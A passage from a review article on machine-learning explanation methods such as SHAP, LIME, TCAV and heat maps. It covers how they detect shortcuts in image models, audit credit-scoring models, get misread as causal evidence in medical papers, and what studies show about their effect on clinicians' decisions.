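Adebayo's team also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings for the defective model.

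| Explanation shown | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more hesitant, but only those who were warned and used TCAV rejected the model. TCAV has an advantage here because users must name the concept in advance, which amounts to having a hypothesis.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute part of this. They show that the similarity measure for heat maps hardly distinguishes good explanations from useless ones. In their image test that did not take a known signal into account, ideal maps scored 0.991 and noise scored 0.996. They replaced the measure with a direct test, training 100 defective and 100 normal networks on drawings of simple shapes and then training a classifier to tell from an explanation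 which kind of network had produced it. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps and 80% to 89% with influence functions.

Explanations can therefore contain traces of a shortcut that people don't notice. This is of little help to an auditor, however, because the classifier learned from dozens of networks with the same planted signal, and nobody could supply such examples for an unknown shortcut.

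### Watermarks in a newer test

A later experiment included Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In the second, half the images of each animal had the watermark, so it couldn't help tell them apart. In the third, the training images had no watermarks.

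Changing the test data exposed the shortcut. The first group of networks had an AUROC of 0.92 on images with the same pattern of watermarks, but 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs. The second group scored 0.89 on both.

The attribution scores did not reveal the shortcut. With all five methods, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance, however the network had been trained. For Gradient SHAP, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 63% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained 2%. The ratio was highest for networks that had never seen a watermark.

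Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect how conspicuous something is in the image. As part of their evidence, they reversed the colour code so that dark pixels had high numbers instead of bright ones. This left the pictures and the accuracy essentially unchanged, but Gradient SHAP now gave the watermarked area less importance with the watermark than without it. The choice of baseline may be one reason, since an all-zero image is black under one code and white under the other.

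Some of the high scores may still be faithful. Networks trained without watermarks dropped from an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.85 on the first kind of test image, so the watermark disturbed their predictions. A network trained on uninformative watermarks may also use those pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath. A highlighted watermark is therefore a reason to run the balanced test, but it doesn't show that the network uses the watermark to predict the label. The experiment didn't cover tabular data, where no input is visually conspicuous.

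### Signals spread across the whole image

Some shortcuts cannot be masked because they have no specific location in the image. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting ultrasound, which shows, among other things, how much oxygen the blood carries. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied calf images from 153 patients with narrowed leg arteries and 142 healthy volunteers, taken with two scanners of the same model.

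The scanners left visible traces, such as streaks from broken sensors. Bender's team corrected these as well as they could, then trained networks to identify the scanner. The networks could still identify it, with an AUROC of 1.0. Even on patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, the AUROC was 0.98 with all the laser wavelengths and 0.74 with only one.

This shows that a shortcut was available. To test whether disease models would use it, the team varied the correlation φ between scanner and disease, which can range from −1 to 1. With equal groups, a φ of −0.5 means that 75% of sick patients were on one scanner and 75% of healthy people on the other. A model trained at −0.5 did well on test data with an equal or stronger correlation in the same direction, but its AUROC fell steadily as the correlation weakened and then reversed. A model trained with no correlation had a stable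 AUROC throughout.

The bias was already evident at a correlation of 0.25 in either direction. With equal groups, that is a split of only 62.5% to 37.5%, which could easily arise if two hospitals recruit different kinds of patients. Identifying the scanner was also much easier than diagnosing the disease (AUROC about 0.77), which makes a model more likely to use the scanner as a shortcut. The two scanners were different versions of the same model, so two identical machines might be harder to tell apart.

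Heat maps were consistent with these results. As the link grew stronger in training, the highlights shifted from the tissue to areas above the skin and to an arc of scanner noise. The team could interpret this shift because they had trained a series of models with known links and knew what each scanner's noise looked like. An auditor with one model would have seen only some bright areas above the skin.

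Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025) reported in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* that a patient's sex can also act as a shortcut in models trained on photoacoustic images. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) propose a more systematic way to use heat maps when the auditor suspects that a model relies on such an attribute. They compare three models: the one under audit, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict sex. For each model, they rank the regions of the image by average importance. They then check whether the audited model's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than the balanced model's ranking would explain.

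They tested this on chest X-rays, using training data in which almost all patients with fluid around the lungs were women and almost all those without it were men. The resulting partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.92, and they moved towards zero as the training data became more balanced.

Their study also shows why it is misleading to test for bias by predicting an attribute from a network's internal values, as analysts often do. A network can encode a patient's sex without using it for the diagnosis. For one network design, sex was predictable with an AUROC of 0.92 in the biased model and 0.91 in the balanced one. Comparing accuracy across the four combinations of sex and disease is a simpler test for bias, and the rankings mainly help by showing where in the image to look.

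### Generating suspects

Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal a shortcut that nobody already suspects. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that validation and test sets often contain the same shortcut as the training data. SpRAy, one method it covers, groups the attribution maps of many images by similarity, so that a person can look for groups that suggest the model is using an odd strategy.

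*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that a shortcut a model uses consistently may not show in every explanation, so it is important to examine many maps together. Reviewing many maps by hand takes expert time, which *RoentMod* (2025) lists as one drawback of heat maps. *RoentMod* instead uses a generative model to alter chest X-rays, which turns the search for shortcuts into a series of swap tests.

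AI agents may take over some of the reviewing. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), agents look at X-rays in which one of a network's internal features is active, and rate from 0 to 10 whether the feature marks a collapsed lung or something irrelevant. One of the prompts mentions that every positive training case has a chest drain, which gave that agent a possible shortcut to look for. Any shortcut that a person or an agent suspects still has to be confirmed with a swap or a balanced test set.

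### Credit scoring

Lenders have the same problem with tabular data, where the unwanted signal may be a stand-in for race or sex. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) simplified a model of loan default by training boosted trees on 87 inputs from Lending Club, a US lending platform, and ranking the inputs by SHAP. A more transparent model that used only the top ten inputs predicted about as well as the boosted trees. Neither model was very accurate, and the boosted trees had an AUROC of 0.67.

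As in the falls study, the model did not need the dropped inputs. But SHAP may not have been needed to choose the ten that remained, since nine of them also ranked in the top ten by logistic regression coefficients.

Because correlated inputs can distort a SHAP ranking, Schwartz and colleagues also took the top 25 inputs and dropped the lower-ranked member of each highly correlated pair, unless it was in the top ten. The boosted trees had an AUROC of 0.666 with the 20 inputs that remained and 0.664 with the original top 20, a negligible difference. They report that removing a top-ten input often makes the model worse, but give no figures. The rule also exempts the inputs an auditor would most want to test. Renting a home and having a mortgage were both in the top ten and probably carry much of the same information.

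The team also seems to misread an interaction plot. The plot appeared to show that people with high incomes and small loans default more than people with low incomes and large loans, which the team calls contrary to financial sense. But an interaction score is only what remains after subtracting each input's separate effect. In this model those separate effects ran in the expected direction, so the total predicted risk may have been sensible.

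After a lender deletes a protected attribute such as sex, other inputs can stand in for it, as in the census model described earlier. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the first model's Shapley values. Suppose a lender's model adds 10 points of risk for renting and subtracts 10 for living in a city. If everyone in group A rents in a city and everyone in group B does neither, both groups get the same predicted risk. But the Shapley values for renting and city living are +5 and −5 points in group A and −5 and +5 in group B, so the second model can separate the groups perfectly.

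This finds differences that a comparison of approval rates would miss, and the auditor doesn't have to guess which input is the stand-in. But the second model would also succeed if the groups differed in income and the lender used income for legitimate reasons, so a positive result can show the auditor where to look but doesn't prove that the lender has discriminated. The auditor also can't trust the scores if the developer built the model to hide its use of a sensitive input from SHAP and LIME.

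A refused applicant usually wants to know only what would have led to approval. Schwartz's team wrote for banks and regulators and didn't test explanations on applicants. A lender can answer the applicant's question by masking, for example by substituting a smaller loan amount or lower debts.

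## Using the scores in research papers and at the bedside

Medical researchers usually want to learn about the disease rather than the model, and some read a SHAP ranking as a guide to what causes the disease. *Towards precision medicine in Tourette syndrome*, for example, says that SHAP identifies the factors that influence a prediction, thereby "providing a scientific foundation for clinical decision-making". But a treatment decision depends on how changing one of those factors would affect the patient, and even a score that is perfectly faithful to the model doesn't measure that.

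Researchers outside medicine also often use SHAP and LIME to draw conclusions about the data rather than the model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that had used one of them to explain a model. Of these, 42% did this, for instance by concluding that an input has a positive effect on the outcome.

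### The asthma patients who seemed safer

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that is now the standard warning. Trained on hospital records, it had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than the others. This was true in the records because hospitals tended to send patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment more than offset their extra risk. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat at home would have withheld the care that made these patients safer.

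Suppose that 10% of pneumonia patients have asthma, and that 10% of the patients without asthma die. Intensive care reduces deaths among the patients with asthma to 6%, from the 15% who would die on an ordinary ward. A model that receives only the asthma entry predicts a 6% risk of death for patients with asthma and 10% for the others, an average of 9.6% across all patients.

| Question about a patient with asthma | Method | Answer |
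|---|---|---|
| How far does the asthma entry move the prediction from the average? | Interventional SHAP | −3.6 percentage points |
| What would the model predict if the record said "no asthma"? | Masking | 10% instead of 6% |
| Does the entry improve the predictions? | Retraining without it | Yes, since the new model predicts 9.6% for everyone |
| What would the risk be on an ordinary ward? | None of these | 15% |

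The first three answers are consistent with one another and correct about the model. But ablation changes the patient's record without changing their care, so confirming a SHAP ranking by ablation doesn't bring it closer to a causal finding. To estimate the 15%, a researcher would need a randomised trial or an observational study that accounts for the treatment each patient received.

The negative score could still be a useful warning. Researchers found the asthma pattern because an interpretable model displayed it as a rule, and doctors could recognise that acting on the rule would be unsafe.

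### Testing the scores against known effects

Ragodos and colleagues also tested the weaker claim that the scores describe associations in the data. They simulated outcomes that were linear functions of the inputs, so they knew each input's marginal effect, which is how much the outcome changes with that input when the others stay the same. They then trained black-box models on the data, explained them with SHAP and LIME, and checked whether the scores had the same signs as the effects, ranked the inputs in the same order and put the inputs with the largest effects at the top.

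The SHAP and LIME scores typically failed to match the effects of feature ablation, even in sign, and the agreement worsened as the number of inputs grew. Correlation among the inputs, the model's accuracy and the settings of the explanation software all affected the agreement, but the mismatch remained when the inputs were independent and the model predicted well.

For SHAP, much of this follows from the formula given earlier for a linear model, the coefficient times the patient's difference from the average. If the predicted risk rises by 2 points per mmol/L of lactate and the average lactate is 2 mmol/L, lactate gets a score of −2 points for a patient whose level is 1 mmol/L, even though higher lactate raises the predicted risk. If lactate values are spread evenly around their average, even a perfect explanation of a perfect model fails the sign test for half the patients. The experiment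 is therefore good evidence against a common way of reading the scores, but it doesn't show that SHAP is unfaithful to the model.

The team suggests dividing each SHAP score by the difference between the patient's value and the average. Here, −2 divided by −1 gives the correct effect of 2. But this correction can fail when the model isn't linear. An earlier section described two lactate models that gave a patient the same score of +0.10. That patient's lactate was 0.5 below the background average, so the division gives −0.20 for both models, even though predicted risk rises with lactate in one of them.

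Increasing some of LIME's settings brought its explanations closer to the true effects. Averaging the explanations of several accurate models also helped, but combining SHAP with LIME did not. None of the remedies removed the problem. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers can use the scores to propose hypotheses about the data, but need other methods to test them.

### Wording that the evidence supports

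Careful and loose wording can appear in the same paper. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, trained boosted trees on 7,773 egg-retrieval cycles to predict whether fertility treatment would lead to a live birth. They write that SHAP scores "quantify statistical association within the model, not causal effects", but report as a main finding that the contribution of age turns negative between 37 and 38. A score of zero means only that age doesn't move the prediction away from the average for the background patients. The change of sign would come later in a clinic with older patients, so it isn't a biological threshold.

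Embryo quality, the input with the second-highest mean absolute score, combines the quality of the transferred embryos with their number. Level 3 means one high-quality embryo and level 5 means two. Level 5 had the higher average score (+0.42 against +0.24), but the averages come from different patients, so they don't show what a second embryo would do for any one patient. A clinic that treated the higher score as a reason to transfer two embryos would also cause more twin pregnancies.

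The team also retrained the model using only information from before treatment. This version had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.761 on the same test cases for the full model, which included embryo data. The embryo data probably account for most of the gain, although the two models also differ in other inputs. The gain doesn't show that better embryo grades cause births, since the grades partly reflect the woman's age and may also reflect chromosomal problems that the records didn't cover.

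Other papers state the limit briefly. *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies* describes an input with a high SHAP value as "influential for the model, not necessarily causally related to the outcome". *Ordinal Clinical Outcome Modeling with Temporal Validation to Support Hospital Capacity Planning* adds that SHAP values can't replace p-values. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* calls its SHAP patterns "hypothesis-generating and model-specific", although the word "determinants" in its title suggests a stronger claim.

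In *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) point out that an input may also rank highly because of confounding or faulty data. In their main example, a model of *E. coli* infection in intensive care, sedative use is among the top five inputs. Sedated patients are often sicker and more likely to be on a ventilator, so the ranking is no reason to think stopping sedatives would prevent infections.

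The table gives wording for four common results, using lactate as the example.

| Result | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Largest mean absolute SHAP score | "Lactate moved this model's predictions most, relative to the background patients" | "Lactate is the main driver of death" |
| Masking a high lactate lowers the predicted risk | "These predictions depend on lactate" | "Lowering lactate would lower the risk" |
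| Retraining without lactate lowers the AUROC | "Lactate adds information that the other inputs lack" | "Lactate causes the outcome" |
| Retraining without lactate changes nothing | "The other inputs can replace lactate" | "The original model ignores lactate" |

### Clinicians and a biased model

The best-known test of whether explanations help clinicians decide whether to follow a prediction used images and models that are now several years old. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians considered pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and judged how likely each was to be a cause. They saw a standard model's predictions for some patients and a deliberately biased model's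 predictions for others. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw heat maps explaining the predictions.

Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much the predictions changed this, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only (95% interval) | Prediction and heat map (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
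| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the heat maps reduced the loss by 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2). The data are therefore compatible both with no benefit and with recovering more than half the loss.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, reports that one biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density, which revealed the bias to anyone who could interpret them. A faithful explanation offers no protection if the clinician doesn't recognise that the highlighted bones have nothing to do with pneumonia.

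Even with an ordinary model, an explanation may help clinicians little beyond the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. The model's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map raised it further to 88.5%, but the increase was not significant.

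### Trials with attribution scores

In newer studies, clinicians have looked at SHAP or similar scores for patient records. Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, trained models to predict how patients with advanced lung cancer would do on immunotherapy. In their usability study of 100 patients' records, both lung specialists and other physicians made better predictions with the explainable tool. This result is for the tool as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the explanations contributed to the gain.

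Explanations can raise confidence without improving decisions. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians became significantly more confident with an interpretable tool, but their diagnoses did not become significantly more accurate. With so few participants, the study could have missed a real improvement.

In one experiment, 63 surgeons and physicians decided which blood products to order before an operation, with advice from a model. According to *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), they accepted the advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with the result alone or the result and a SHAP plot. Acceptance is only desirable when the advice is right, and *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether explanations help users follow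 correct advice and override wrong advice.

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, used a neural network similar to eCARTv5. They showed 39 nurses and physicians three kinds of explanation:

- attribution scores from integrated gradients;
- the changes to the record that would bring the risk below the alarm threshold;
- a rule listing conditions that are enough to keep the risk high.

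Attribution scores had the strongest effect on trust, understanding and the clinicians' own ranking of the patient's important signs. But all five test patients were high-risk, and an expert had confirmed that they looked high-risk, so the study couldn't show whether the scores also increase trust in a wrong prediction.

People prefer one explanation over another partly because of its format. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which masks one input at a time, among medical students and members of the public. Participants trusted Occlusion-1 more and felt they understood it better. But once the researchers accounted for format, the only clear advantage was for Occlusion-1 results in text over SHAP scores in a chart. This is mildly encouraging for ablation, since people seem able to follow its results when they are written as sentences.

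Clinicians also judge explanations by whether they match expectations. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a cardiovascular specialist approved of a SHAP plot because its top input "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Another participant didn't know what a SHAP value was. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study of 112 clinicians and developers in which developers emphasised interpretability and clinicians looked for clinical plausibility.

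### Making explanations agree with doctors

One response is to build medical expectations into the explanation. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, explained a network that recommends insulin doses. They used a relative of SHAP that also scores pairs of inputs, and estimated the scores by a regression like KernelSHAP's. To the usual error they added a penalty for scores that conflict with medical knowledge:

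error in reproducing the network's outputs + Σ λₖ · (violation of constraint k)

Three experts reviewed the explanations, and the team revised the constraints until the experts agreed that the results made medical sense. With the finished system, junior clinicians chose insulin doses more accurately, senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed, and both groups became more confident.

The penalty changes the explanation but not the dosing network. A larger λ therefore makes the explanation more plausible but less faithful whenever the network does something that doctors wouldn't expect. Some of the constraints concern missing entries. If the network responds to the fact that a test is missing, as the lactate model in the first section did, a constraint that keeps missing entries out of the explanation would hide this. The expert ratings that He and colleagues collected measure agreement with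 medical knowledge, so they can't detect the problem, but masking the entries in the network could.

Researchers rarely check explanations with clinicians. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 169 studies of kidney disease models. Only 16 reported an explanation method, and none of those had clinicians evaluate the explanations comprehensively. Sixty of the 169 used the 400-record dataset that Yang and Zhao re-analysed. Suleiman's team note that explanations of models that detect existing disease often rank creatinine and similar tests highly, as one would expect.

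### Turning predictions into prose

Language models can produce explanations that read like a doctor's reasoning. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely such explanations agree with SHAP. The researchers gave a language model the patient's data and the risk of death predicted by boosted trees, but not the SHAP scores. One version used a single prompt, and the other worked in four steps, including a check of clinical guidelines. The table covers the 14 patients who also had SHAP scores.

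| Average score (0 to 1) | Single prompt | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap with SHAP's top three inputs | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Use of guidelines | 0.143 | 0.762 |
| Plausibility | 0.671 | 0.700 |

Two lists of three inputs have an overlap of 0.2 when they share only one, so both versions agreed poorly with SHAP. The four-step version referred to guidelines far more often, but its reasons were no closer to SHAP's and may have been further away. Fourteen patients are too few to be sure of the difference.

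The language model had only three billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably write better explanations. But one patient's data and the final risk are not enough for any language model to work out which inputs the boosted trees rely on. It would also need the attribution scores or, better, the results of masking.

*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes a system for heart recordings that combines SHAP with a language model. Eleven of 12 cardiologists agreed that its reports increase trust in the prediction. Their answers don't show whether the reports matched the SHAP scores or whether the predictions were trustworthy.

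### Should clinicians see patient-level explanations?

Some researchers think hospitals shouldn't rely on such explanations at all. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that explanation methods can help to describe a model's general behaviour but can't justify a single prediction, because users often can't tell whether an explanation is sensible and fall back on intuition. Babic and colleagues argued in the same year that a post hoc explanation gives little insight into a black-box model. Both groups favor thorough validation, and Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask for evidence of safety and effectiveness instead of explanations.

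Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the objection to patient-level explanations applies mostly to images. A pixel has no meaning by itself, so a clinician who sees a highlighted kidney can't know whether the model recognised a kidney. Body mass index and glucose have clear meanings, so a clinician can judge whether they are sensible reasons for a prediction. Cinà and colleagues also see no need to choose between validation and explanation, because trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation could expose an implausible model before anyone tests it on patients.

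The distinction between pixels and records is useful. In Jabbour's experiment, "age over 80: +30 points" would probably have been easier to question than a heat map that highlighted bones. But even when an input's meaning is clear, the meaning of its score may not be. A high score for lactate may reflect the test result or the fact that someone ordered the test. Two runs of KernelSHAP can also give different top ten features for the same patient.

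Cinà's group describe a clinician who distrusts a prediction because the explanation scores a worrying laboratory result as unimportant. That distrust is reasonable only if the explanation is faithful. The score could be near zero because the model ignores the result or because opposite contributions cancelled out, as they did for fever in an earlier example. Masking the result would show whether it affects the prediction by itself.

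Cinà and colleagues compare the misuse of explanations to the misuse of p-values, which researchers address with training rather than by abandoning significance tests. Training would help with the causal misreadings described above, but it can't help a clinician detect an unfaithful score, because the plot doesn't show whether a score is faithful.

The critics understate what the scores can do. SHAP found inputs that the models relied on in all nine of Fan's comparisons on hospital records. Validation also has gaps, since a COVID-19 detector that relies on a shortcut can pass a test at another hospital whose data contain the same shortcut. But the critics are right that validation should decide whether a hospital uses a model. The trials above give little evidence that explanations help clinicians override wrong predictions. For now, the scores seem more useful to developers and auditors,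 who can check them by ablation, than to clinicians who have only the plot.

### What guidelines and regulators ask for

Two recent guidelines apply to prediction models, TRIPOD+AI for reporting and PROBAST+AI for assessing the risk of bias. Zhang and colleagues write that both focus more on complete methods and bias than on how to produce and check an explanation. According to Malcom and Smith, US Food and Drug Administration guidance calls for developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review the reasoning. Cinà and colleagues also mention the transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act.

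An ablation study in a technical file could show a regulator that the explanation on the screen matches the model's behaviour, but it wouldn't by itself give a clinician anything to review. Masking could also supply the explanation. For the patient with high lactate and low blood pressure in the earlier example, the screen could display a message that the model would predict a risk of 10% instead of 60% if the lactate entry were normal. The message should refer to the model and the entry, because "with a normal lactate, the risk would be 10%" sounds like a promise about treatment.

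Zhang and colleagues propose adding three checks to the guidelines. Investigators should confirm that the explanations make clinical sense, that they stay stable when repeated (for example, over 1,000 resampled datasets), and that the leading inputs have a plausible biological or clinical link to the outcome. These checks can catch noise and some shortcuts, but none tests whether the explanations are faithful to the model. Software that ignored the model and always listed age, lactate and blood pressure would pass all three. Zhang and colleagues mention permutation importance, but only as an optional complement to SHAP. Requiring it, or a masking test with random inputs for comparison, would detect such software without retraining.
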